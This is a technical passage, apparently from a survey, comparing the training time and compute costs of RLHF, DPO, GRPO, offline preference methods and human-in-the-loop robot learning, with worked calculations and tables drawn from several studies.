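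### Asynchronous training and staleness

Asynchronous training extends this overlap to the whole process. Some GPUs generate responses continuously while others update the policy, and the copy of the policy used for generation receives new parameters at intervals. In some systems the new parameters arrive partway through a response, so its beginning and end come from different versions of the policy.

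Overlapping generation and updating saves time only by using GPUs when they would otherwise be idle, so the gain should be largest when response lengths vary a lot. If each stage already kept all the GPUs fully busy, giving each stage half of them would double the time it took, and the run would be no faster.

Noukhovitch and colleagues brought this approach to RLHF in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024). *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it and three later systems, AReaL, LlamaRL and PipelineRL, as demonstrating speedups of up to three times for complete training runs.

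The cost is staleness, because the policy learns from responses that an older version wrote. A standard correction multiplies each response's contribution to the update by an importance weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\,\vert\,x)}{\mu(y\,\vert\,x)}$$

where μ is the version that generated response y to prompt x, and π_θ is the version in training. The weight compensates for responses that the older version wrote more or less often than the current one would.

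The difficulty is that the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. A few responses can then determine the whole update. Huang and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

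where w_i is the weight of response i in the batch. Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one of them has a weight of 10 and the others have weights of 1, it falls to about 1.6, and the update is nearly as noisy as if the batch held one or two responses.

In their experiments, the effective sample size fell before training collapsed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with responses up to 10 updates old, capping every weight at 8. Of the settings they tried for limiting or discarding extreme weights, this cap delayed collapse the longest, but the effective sample size still fell, and reward and test accuracy then dropped sharply.

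The paper's method, VCPO, reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size is low and changes the baseline subtracted from each reward. On a task with long responses and tool use, it matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105, using responses at most two updates old. Training collapsed in a run with the same staleness that only limited the importance weights. The 2.5-fold speedup therefore required changing the algorithm as well as the scheduling.

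The staleness a run tolerates also depends on the learning rate, which determines how far the policy moves with each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both staleness and learning rate in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models using plain GRPO, without any extra correction for staleness, and refreshed the generating copy every 8, 16 or 32 updates.

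| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Refresh every 16 | Refresh every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse | Collapse |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse |

Whether a run was stable depended on the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore meant halving the learning rate to stay stable. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the larger model at the longest interval collapsed at the same points. The thresholds would probably differ for other models and for methods that correct for staleness.

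Among the runs that collapsed, the refresh interval did not affect the timing of the collapse. They collapsed after 32 updates at the highest learning rate and after 320 at the lowest. Some improved at first in both training reward and test accuracy, then lost their gains. Timing only the first 200 updates of the run at 10⁻⁷ with the longest interval would have made the method look fast and successful.

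Lowering the learning rate can slow learning. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the only stable run had the lowest learning rate and learned more gradually than the others. If a stable asynchronous run needs more updates to reach the same quality, it loses some of the time it saves on each update.

Mild staleness may do no harm. With APRIL, about 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from responses begun by an earlier version of the policy, yet accuracy mostly followed the same curve as in ordinary training and sometimes ended higher. OPPO delayed about a fifth of responses, nearly all by a single step. But Yan and colleagues also tested training with a staleness of 5, and the model learned more slowly per step and ended up worse.

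### Throughput and time to a given quality

Throughput is the amount a system processes per second, whether tokens, responses or updates. The time needed to reach a given quality depends on two other quantities, the time per step and the number of steps:

$$T_{\text{quality}} = n_{\text{steps}} \times t_{\text{step}}$$

The 14-billion-parameter runs by Kim and colleagues show how different the rankings can be. Kim and colleagues report how many responses each method generated before it reached an average accuracy of 57.0% on maths benchmarks. Dividing that number by the responses per step gives the number of steps, and multiplying the steps by the average step time gives the hours.

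| Method | Responses per second | Responses to reach 57.0% | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33 | 4.10 million | 500 | 34 |
| Pilot-Commit | 41 | 2.15 million | 175 | 15 |
| DAPO | 54 | 4.92 million | 200 | 25 |

Throughput and the number of responses generated are both misleading measures of training time. DAPO has the highest throughput, but Pilot-Commit reaches the target 10 hours earlier. DAPO also generates 20% more responses than GRPO, but finishes in about three-quarters of the time because it needs far fewer updates.

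These hours exclude the accuracy tests that the team ran every five steps. GRPO's figure may also be too low, because it covers the full 500 steps of its run and Kim and colleagues mark the target as higher than GRPO's peak. With 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, the target was 54.3%, and DAPO did not reach it within its training budget.

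## Training times that language-model papers report side by side

Papers that propose an alignment method often include a short table of training times. These times usually cover a fixed number of steps or passes over a dataset, as they do in all four comparisons examined here, and don't measure how long a method takes to reach a target quality. Whether a gap in hours reflects the methods themselves depends on which activities the times include, how many processors each run used and how good the resulting models were.

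### A hundredfold gap between PPO and an offline method

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO took 95 to 120 hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model, while the paper's own method, WSPO, took 54 minutes. PPO took 106 to 133 times as long.

WSPO first aligns a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, for example with DPO. It then trains the large model on stored responses, so that its probabilities shift in the same direction as the small model's did. The loss for a response y to a prompt x is

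$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\,\vert\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,\vert\,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\,\vert\,x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\,\vert\,x)}\right)^2$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response, π_θ is the large model in training, π_ref is the large model before training, and π_before and π_after are the small model before and after its alignment. The constant γ sets how far the large model moves. Suppose alignment doubled the small model's probability of a response. With γ at 0.1, the loss reaches zero when the large model's probability of that response has risen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. As with DPO, the models only assign probabilities to existing text.

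Zhu and colleagues list the same configuration for WSPO and PPO, with eight H100s, batches of 32, sequences of 4,000 tokens and 5,724 steps. Those steps process about 183,000 examples, which matches three passes over UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs that they use for their benchmark tests. A WSPO step took 0.57 seconds and a PPO step took 60 to 75 seconds.

The PPO hours include sampling. If each step used 32 prompts, the policy generated 183,000 responses, whereas WSPO trained on responses that other models had already written. But sampling alone probably doesn't explain the 60-second steps. With the round hardware figures used earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model can generate 500-token responses in about 2.3 seconds. The update should also be quick, since WSPO's half-second step includes one. A PPO step should take about 10 seconds, even with a value model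 and several passes over each batch. The rest of the time probably comes from slow software or much longer responses, so a better PPO implementation might reduce the ratio severalfold.

PPO also needs a reward model and WSPO an aligned small model, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues leave out the training of both because they consider the two "roughly equivalent". As with a shared dataset, leaving them out affects only the ratio between the methods' training times. By the counting rules given earlier, aligning the small model with DPO takes about 24 billion operations for every token position in a pair, and WSPO's own training takes about 62 billion. At the same speed, aligning the small model would take about 20 minutes. Adding 20 minutes to both methods' times lowers the ratio to between 76 and 96.

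The paper gives no benchmark score for the PPO model it timed. It directly compares the quality of WSPO and PPO only on a toy task that rewards summaries of 20 to 30 tokens, where the two did about equally well. Zhu and colleagues write that PPO can explore beyond the dataset, and they suggest running WSPO as a first stage before PPO.

On the benchmarks, the paper compares WSPO with DPO instead. WSPO raised the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, from 39.7% to 49.6%, while with DPO it was 39.3%. The paper does not report DPO's training time, but DPO processes both responses in each pair, so it would need about 1.8 times as many operations as WSPO, or roughly 1.6 hours on the same machine. Offline training in general, rather than WSPO in particular, therefore accounts for most of the hundredfold gap with this PPO run. WSPO's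 advantage over DPO is in its scores, and its training time is probably more than half of DPO's.

### Wall-clock time and GPU-hours

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to compare two accounts of the same event and extract the clauses that agree, those that conflict, and those that appear in only one account. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, each for three passes over the data. GRPO's reward came mostly from comparing the output with a known correct answer.

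The table below gives their estimated training times per task and the GPU-hours calculated from those times. The last column is the average of their F1 scores for the largest model, Qwen-3-8B, over the four tasks. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds. Without training, the best prompts scored 47.9.

| Method | H100 GPUs | Wall-clock hours | GPU-hours | Average F1 |
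|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 67.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 49.5 |
| GRPO | 2 to 4 | 80.0 | 160 to 320 | 61.8 |

GRPO ran for 80 hours, 2.5 times as long as DPO. It used two to four GPUs, so it took 4.9 to 9.8 times as many GPU-hours. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of GPUs as four, which would make the ratio 9.8.

The wall-clock figure is useful to someone who already has four GPUs free and wants to know when each run will finish. Someone who rents GPUs by the hour pays according to the GPU-hour ratio. The wall-clock figure also depends on how much hardware each algorithm is given, and Hossain and Karmaker could have given DPO more. With perfect scaling, DPO would have finished in 16 hours on two GPUs or 8 hours on four, and the wall-clock ratio would have equalled the GPU-hour ratio. Scaling is rarely perfect, so the true wall-clock ratio would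 be somewhat lower.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the number of responses, since GRPO generated eight per prompt and DPO trained on two. Per response, GRPO used only 1.2 to 2.5 times as much GPU time as DPO, even though it had to generate every one. Generating four responses per prompt would have cut GRPO's GPU time considerably, with unknown effects on quality.

Operation counts predict relative training time well for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the two methods that generate nothing during training. Both used LoRA with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating the forward pass, so an update takes about 6N operations per token. DPO adds 2N for the reference model and processes two responses instead of one, so it should take 2.7 times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and the measured ratio is 3.0.

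The DPO time excludes making the preference pairs. The preferred response was the correct answer, and the rejected one was usually a flawed attempt by a 1-billion-parameter model, so that model had to be run on the training set. Hossain and Karmaker report that evaluating a model on one task took 6 to 12 hours for 4,513 test items. At that speed, the 16,916 training items would take 22 to 45 hours, about as long as the DPO training. A model this small should run faster than most of those they evaluated, but generating its responses may still have taken significant time.

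The study also reports the hours without a model size, although it trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The three methods produced results of different quality. On the conflict task, Qwen-3-8B scored 18.6 after DPO, below the 22.7 it scored with prompting alone. GRPO took longer than DPO and achieved better results, so neither ratio compares the time needed to reach the same result.

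### The cost of choosing which data to train on

Training on fewer preference pairs can take less time, but the pairs must first be selected. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) select them using a model already trained with DPO and the version from before that training. For each pair, they compute s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l), the quantity inside the DPO loss, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. A small value means the aligned model hardly separates the preferred response from the rejected one. These pairs give larger updates, and Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns more from them.

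One paper reports that DPO took 126 minutes on the full Skywork dataset of 77,000 pairs, while the whole selection procedure took 83 minutes. It describes training on all the data as 51.8% slower than training on the selected subset. The same 43-minute difference is a 34.1% reduction when measured against the longer time.

The 83 minutes do include scoring the data. Had Qi and colleagues timed only the training on the subset, it would have taken about 13 minutes, and they could have claimed a tenfold speedup. Scoring must therefore have taken about 70 minutes, or 85% of the total. This is close to what operation counts suggest. Scoring needs a forward pass through two models, 4N per token, and DPO training needs 8N. With models of equal size, keeping a fraction ρ of the data therefore costs

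$$\frac{C_{\text{selected}}}{C_{\text{full}}}\approx\frac{1}{2}+\rho$$

At ρ = 0.1 this gives 60% of the full training time, or 76 minutes. At ρ = 0.5 the saving disappears.

Reusing the scores in later runs would reduce the average time per run, and so would a smaller scoring model. In a separate test on reward models, Qi and colleagues scored the data with a pair of Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.9%. If the change affects DPO as little, the whole procedure might take about half an hour.

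The reported times exclude training the scoring model, which Qi and colleagues took from earlier public work. A developer without a suitable aligned model would have to train one first, and the procedure might then take longer than using all the data. Qi and colleagues mention A100s or H100s but do not state how many the timed runs used, so GPU-hours cannot be calculated.

Training on the selected pairs saved time and also gave better results than training on the full dataset, with length-adjusted win rates of 20.6% and 18.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o. But training on a random 10% of the pairs, which needs no scoring and should take about 13 minutes, reached 19.6%. On this dataset, the 70 minutes of scoring added only one percentage point over a random subset, and most of the speedup was available without the method. On the other three datasets, random selection did slightly worse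 than using all the data, so the case for scoring is stronger there.

### Moving cost from training to use

Some methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and change what happens each time someone uses it. In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Halloran (2026) tested whether this could make models that operate file tools refuse harmful requests in friendly wording, such as "please look through these log files for credentials."

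Halloran's method, RAG-Pref, stores preferred and rejected responses in a searchable database. For each query, it retrieves the most similar stored responses and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred ones and avoid the rejected ones. It does not train a policy on the resulting outputs. Halloran calls this "online" alignment because it happens during use, which differs from both meanings of the term discussed earlier.

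According to the paper, RAG-Pref's preparation is 7,824 times faster than DPO's. DPO training took 13.3 hours for a 14-billion-parameter model, while building RAG-Pref's database took about 6 seconds. Both ran on a single Nvidia L40S and used the same preference data. However, each answer takes more computation with RAG-Pref because the model also has to process examples retrieved from the database. Answering the 115 test prompts took 1.4 hours after DPO and 1.8 hours with RAG-Pref. Including preparation and answering, DPO took 14.7 hours and RAG-Pref took 1.8, so RAG-Pref was about 8 times faster overall.

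It shrinks further with every query. Let P be the preparation time of each method and q its time per query. The two methods have used the same total time after

$$n^*=\frac{P_{\text{trained}}-P_{\text{free}}}{q_{\text{free}}-q_{\text{trained}}}$$

queries, provided that the training-free method is slower per query. RAG-Pref takes 0.4 hours longer over 115 prompts, or 12.5 seconds per prompt. Dividing 13.3 hours by 12.5 seconds gives about 3,800 queries. The table applies the same formula to OPAD, an earlier training-free method that adjusts the probabilities of the next token while the model generates.

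| Method | Preparation (hours) | Answering 115 prompts (hours) | Queries after which DPO is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 | 1.4 | |
| RAG-Pref | 0.0017 | 1.8 | 3,800 |
| OPAD | 0 | 5.4 | 380 |

A public chatbot might pass 3,800 queries within minutes, while a researcher running a few hundred test prompts would not reach that number. OPAD needs no preparation, but it becomes the more computationally demanding choice after a tenth as many queries as RAG-Pref.

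The break-even estimate is rough, since rounding in the published hours alone could put it anywhere from 3,100 to 5,100 queries. Halloran's refusal tests used ten responses per prompt, and if the timings cover all ten, the break-even point is about 38,000 responses. DPO training made 15 passes over the data, but Halloran reports that it converged quickly. If five passes were enough, the break-even point would fall to about 1,300 queries. The extra time per query would also differ on a busier server or one that handles more queries at once.

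More importantly, the formula is useful only if both methods work. For this model, the refusal rate was 16% before any alignment, 18% after DPO and 64% with RAG-Pref, so DPO's shorter time per query is of little use to a developer who needs the model to refuse. A break-even calculation would be more informative for Llama-3.2-1B, where the two methods came closest (31% for DPO and 28% for RAG-Pref), but Halloran timed only the larger model. Combining the methods raised the refusal rate on the 14-billion-parameter model to 68%, but it requires both DPO's training time and RAG-Pref's extra time per query.

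### Teacher generation and the division of GPUs

In the studies so far, the offline methods used responses that someone else had already generated or whose generation nobody timed. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, reports complete training times on 64 H100s for GRPO and for off-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a larger teacher's responses. These times include the teacher's generation and scoring.

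For a student model with 0.8 billion parameters, distillation took 85 hours and GRPO took 61. For one with 9 billion, they took 104 and 90. Distillation, which learns from another model's outputs, was slower at both sizes than GRPO, which generates its own outputs throughout training. Distillation time rose by only 22% although the student was eleven times larger, which suggests that most of the time was spent running the teacher. Using downloaded responses would avoid that time.

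The way a team divides its GPUs can have a similar effect. *RPO* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning on only part of a reasoning chain, so the policy generates fewer tokens. It reports cutting training time to as little as 7.4% of GRPO's for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Only one of the machine's eight Nvidia H20s did the sampling, which slows GRPO the most because it generates the most tokens.

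In a hypothetical run, generation takes 9 hours on one GPU and the update takes 1 hour, with no overlap. A method that generates a tenth as many tokens cuts the total from 10 hours to 1.9, making the run 5.3 times as fast. If all eight GPUs shared the generation equally, the same method would cut the total from 2.1 hours to 1.1, making the run only 1.9 times as fast. *RPO* notes that many factors affect training speed and proposes generated tokens per sample as a fairer comparison.

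### What a timing table can support

A table of training times is most useful for estimating how long training will take in a stated configuration. Someone with similar data and two to four H100s can expect a GRPO run like Hossain and Karmaker's to take about 80 hours per task, plus time for any tuning runs, which none of the four comparisons includes. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its method takes about twice as long as SimPO, a simpler method, in the same Mistral-7B setup, but it describes these timings as a wall-clock diagnostic, not a complete FLOPs study independent of hardware.

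A general ranking is justified only if the ratio stays about the same when the software, group size, division of GPUs and number of later queries change. The calculations here show that changing just one of these can alter the ratio by a factor of two or more. Rankings are most reliable when one method uses fewer resources by every measure and also gives better results. Supervised fine-tuning meets this test in Hossain and Karmaker's study, with the fewest GPU-hours and the highest score on every task. But the training data in that study contained a correct answer for each prompt, which preference datasets for open-ended conversation lack.

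## Timings when trajectories come from games, simulators and robots

The timings so far come from language models, which can write a trajectory on their own. A policy that controls a game character or a robot must wait after each action for the environment to return a new state or image. Each such exchange is called an environment step. A physics simulator can run far faster than real time, but many modern games have to run at playing speed to be rendered. A robot arm needs time to complete each movement, and adding GPUs does not shorten that time as it does for text generation.

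### The parts of a run

If the parts of a run follow one another, its total time is

$$T = n\,(t_{\text{env}}+t_{\text{policy}}) + u\,t_{\text{update}} + q\,t_{\text{query}}$$

where n is the number of environment steps, t_env is the time the environment needs for one step, and t_policy is the time the policy needs to choose an action. The run also makes u updates and puts q queries to a person, which take t_update and t_query each.

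A hypothetical run has 120,000 environment steps, 120,000 updates that take 10 milliseconds each and 900 human comparisons that take 4 seconds each. The policy needs 2 milliseconds to choose an action. The simulator runs 1,000 steps per second. The game and the robot run 10, slow enough for the policy to choose during each step. The robot also needs someone to put objects back between attempts. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, whole sessions on a cable-routing task lasted about three times as long as the recorded robot motion, which excludes resets, object placement and operator pauses. The example uses the same ratio for the robot.

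| Minutes spent on | Fast simulator | Real-time game | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Resets and pauses | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Choosing actions | 4 | within the step | within the step |
| Updates | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Human comparisons | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 280 | 680 |

Suppose an offline method is given trajectories and labels that have already been collected, and needs the same updates. It takes 20 minutes in all three cases, so it looks 4 times as fast as the online method in the simulator, 14 times as fast in the game and 34 times as fast on the robot, even though neither algorithm has changed.

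In practice, some of the parts overlap. A person can compare clips while the policy trains. Several copies of a simulator can also run at the same time, but running robots in parallel requires buying more of them.

### From fifty million steps to stored segments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saved human time by relying on easily generated environment steps. Their system runs three processes at once. The policy acts and learns from a reward model's scores, a person compares pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and the system keeps training the reward model on the comparisons received so far.

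Their Atari runs used 50 million timesteps and 5,500 human queries. At 15 timesteps per second, the speed of the clips shown to people, the timesteps amount to 926 hours of play, or 39 days. Training took about a day on 16 processor cores and one GPU, so the games ran roughly 39 times as fast as real time, including the time spent on learning. Each query showed two clips of 25 timesteps, so people saw about 0.55% of the play.

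The contractors answered an average query in 3 to 5 seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Paying someone the same wage to watch all the gameplay once would have cost about $6,700. Labelling ran alongside training, so those 5 hours did not necessarily add to the total time. On simulated robots, training with 700 queries (35 to 58 minutes of labelling at the contractors' speed) nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward.

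The reinforcement learning algorithms in that study learn from fresh experience and then discard it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead keeps all past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model, so PEBBLE rescores the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes. It also starts with 10,000 steps in which the policy seeks out unfamiliar states without human input, so that the first clips are varied enough to be worth comparing.

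With 1,400 queries on simulated walking tasks, PEBBLE matched its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. A PPO version of the earlier method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries. A script answered these queries using the true reward, and training might take more queries if a person answered them. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as scripted ones.

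In both papers, the authors also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, giving the feedback themselves. PEBBLE needed 50 queries and the earlier system needed 900. This suggests that PEBBLE needs less feedback, but nobody ran the two side by side or measured the quality of the backflips on a common scale.

Whether reusing experience saves time depends on the environment. Suppose it halves the environment steps in the hypothetical run and doubles the updates, with the same number of queries. The total falls from 680 minutes to 400 on the robot, but rises from 86 minutes to 103 in the fast simulator, where the extra updates take longer than the steps they replace.

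Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed the environment from training altogether. Their method, CPL, learns from stored segments of behaviour, and they show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is one action long and both start from the same state. The loss for a preferred segment (+) and a rejected one (−) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^+_t\,\vert\,s^+_t)-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^-_t\,\vert\,s^-_t)\Bigr)$$

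where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t, α is a constant, and the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. The loss assumes that people prefer the segment whose actions are closer to what an ideal policy would do, even if neither segment reaches the goal. Under this assumption the policy's own probabilities can replace a reward model, as in DPO.

CPL took 10.2 hours for 200,000 training steps on images with one Titan RTX GPU. P-IQL, which learns a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy, took 16.5 hours, or 1.6 times as long. Both methods train offline, so neither time includes environment steps. The ratio therefore measures the time CPL saves by training one network instead of four, not the time it would save over online training.

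Hejna and colleagues tested an online method, PPO, but call the comparison unfair because PPO used 3.84 million additional steps. The time those steps would take depends almost entirely on the environment. They would take 64 minutes at 1,000 steps per second and 107 hours at 10 steps per second.

### An hour of fine-tuning and a day of play

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports times for both kinds of training in a commercial video game, *Bleeding Edge*. The agent sees only the screen and has to run from a starting point to one of three jumppads, which launch players toward the main battlefield. It first learned to imitate human players, so it used all three pads. The researchers wanted it to always choose one particular pad.

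They let the agent play and stored 1,000 of its trajectories for training. A rule ranked these, with the preferred pad first, another pad second and no pad last, and shorter runs ahead of longer ones. A reward model learned from the resulting comparisons. They then used it in two ways:

- In preference fine-tuning, the reward model scored the stored trajectories, and the agent learned to imitate the best 20%. This took less than an hour on four A6000 GPUs.
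- In online alignment, the agent played 9,600 new episodes, and the reward model scored each one. This took one machine about a day per seed, meaning per independent repetition of the run.

The day is almost entirely the game's own running time, which accounts for most of the offline stage's apparent speedup of at least 24 times (an hour against a day). An episode lasts up to 100 steps at 10 steps per second, so 9,600 episodes can take up to 26.7 hours, and faster training hardware would barely shorten this. Each update used 16 episodes, so 16 machines playing at once could in principle have finished the play for one seed in about 100 minutes, using the same total machine time.

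The hardware also differs. The A6000s trained a network, while the online machine had two older Tesla M60s for rendering the game. In GPU-hours, the ratio would be at least 12 instead of 24, but that would still treat an hour on two very different processors as equal.

The hour of fine-tuning also excludes the time spent collecting the 1,000 stored trajectories, which represent up to 2.8 hours of play by the same agent, and preparing the reward model that ranked them. Jelley and colleagues generated the labels automatically, so neither time includes human judging.

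Preference fine-tuning only partly shifted the agent toward choosing the desired pad, and online alignment then made the choice reliable. For the right-hand pad, a day of online alignment alone reached a success rate of only about 40%. With fine-tuning first, a day was enough to align the agent fully. Comparing a day of online training with and without the extra hour of fine-tuning therefore shows that the hour was clearly worthwhile.

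### Training times on physical robots

In robot studies, people often guide learning more directly than by making comparisons. An operator watches the robot learn and takes control when it gets stuck, and the policy learns from these interventions as well as from its own attempts. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents PACT, which adds a preference-based correction to this procedure. On five tasks with a physical arm, PACT's training time averaged 63.0 minutes, compared with 80.7 for HIL-SERL, an established method that also learns from interventions.

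On assembly, the hardest task, PACT reached 62.5% success in 122 minutes, while HIL-SERL reached 10.0% in 140 minutes. Both methods used the same robot and training pipeline, so this is much better evidence than a comparison across papers. The difference in average time probably understates PACT's advantage, because HIL-SERL would have needed longer to match PACT's success rate on assembly.

Robot minutes from different papers may not measure the same thing. *Mulligan* counts recorded motion, while the headline figures for the earlier systems it compares itself with are wall-clock hours. At *Mulligan*'s threefold ratio between the two, 60 minutes of recorded motion would equal 180 minutes of wall-clock time.

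Training steps can take very different amounts of time, so counting them does not solve this. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections. A reinforcement learning step took roughly ten times as long because it updates several networks. HG-DAgger completed more steps in the same time but did not succeed more often, apparently because it overfitted to the few corrections available. The study therefore gives every method the same wall-clock budget.

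Human effort is also easy to undercount. Many of these studies report an intervention rate, the share of steps during which the operator is in control. *Res-HIL* (2026) points out that this equals the share of interaction time under human control if all steps take the same time. But the operator also has to watch the robot the rest of the time. In a 63-minute run with a hypothetical intervention rate of 20%, the operator is occupied for the full 63 minutes, including about 13 minutes of steering.

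Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck" because fatigue and cost limit how long training can run. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to make most of the interventions, which cut human interventions by 57%. Working hours would fall by as much only if the operator could do other work between interventions.

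The operator's choices affect training time too. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions significantly affected convergence, and that letting the robot explore was often better than guiding it frequently. The study used the same operator for all its online runs, since differences between operators could otherwise skew a comparison of algorithms.

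Live intervention can remove a simulator's speed advantage. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), an installer guided a simulated robot as it moved, so the simulator ran at 10 steps per second. Each online method had three hours, or 108,000 steps. At the speed of the Atari runs, which includes learning, 108,000 steps would take about three minutes. Christiano and colleagues could run that fast because their labellers compared recorded clips and didn't have to respond while the game was running.

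### Who produced the stored trajectories

Offline methods for control tasks do not necessarily use fewer resources overall. They need no environment steps during training, but someone has to produce the trajectories, as with stored preference pairs, and often it is the team that later trains on them.

For CPL, Hejna and colleagues first trained policies until they succeeded about half the time, then ran each for 2,500 episodes. Their labels came from another model, which they had trained to 100% success, partly on further online data. This is reasonable for a controlled benchmark, but it means each task had already been solved before the 10.2 hours began. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses the CPL loss without human labels, preferring whichever segment makes more progress along a few expert demonstrations.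 A pretrained policy still has to collect the trajectories in the environment, and on a physical robot each step of that collection would take as long as a step of online training.

Using existing trajectories or reusing new ones reduces the time spent on collection, as it does with preference datasets. Jelley and colleagues used 9,875 hours of human play for the imitation stage, which the game's servers had already recorded. Their 1,000 agent trajectories could be used for both the left and the right pad, since only the ranking rule changed.

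Stored trajectories must also cover the situations that the new policy will meet. In a game or on a robot, one different action changes what the policy sees next, so small errors can lead it into states missing from the data. Jelley and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on 300 trajectories that all reached a jumppad, yet the agent reached one in only 89% of episodes. Totals can also hide gaps. Many of the agent's trajectories reached the right-hand pad, but only 1% of these began at the two starting points on the right, where half of all episodes start.

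Hejna and colleagues explain the problem mathematically. A few thousand comparisons cannot determine how a policy behaves across far more states and actions. Many policies therefore achieve the same loss, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. Their remedy gives the rejected segment less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions. This makes the policy safer to run but adds no information about situations missing from the data.

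Generating new trajectories does not guarantee coverage either. The agent that struggled with the right-hand pad was training online, but it rarely reached the pad from the right-hand starting points, so it had few successes to learn from. PPO did not consistently beat CPL despite its 3.84 million extra steps.

Human judgments also need to remain valid for new trajectories. Christiano and colleagues tested a version in which the policy kept playing but all the labels came from the beginning of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

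## Experiments that change only how fresh the samples are

PPO with a frozen reward model needs extra computation to generate and score new responses, but these add no human judgments beyond those DPO can learn from directly. The extra computation is worthwhile only if training on fresh responses makes better use of those judgments. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether it does, first by comparing whole methods and then by changing only the source of the responses.

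### The 2024 dispute over PPO and DPO

In early 2024, DPO held many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while companies had used PPO for products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that DPO's loss can favour behaviour nobody wants. In their example, a model has only three possible responses, and the dataset contains one comparison, which favours the first response over the second. The reference model gives each of these two a probability of 0.5 and never gives the third. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first and second responses, the DPO loss is

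$$\log\bigl(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\bigr)$$

The loss is smallest when b is 0, whatever a is. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the lowest possible loss, although nobody has judged the third response. PPO samples from the policy as it trains, so it would sample the third response and penalize the policy heavily for departing from the reference model. The example is extreme because real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the problem is the same one that Hejna and colleagues describe in control tasks.

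Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, in which the model repeatedly writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to ordinary DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%. The differences were much larger on programming contests, where tests on the code replaced the reward model. With ten submissions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO.

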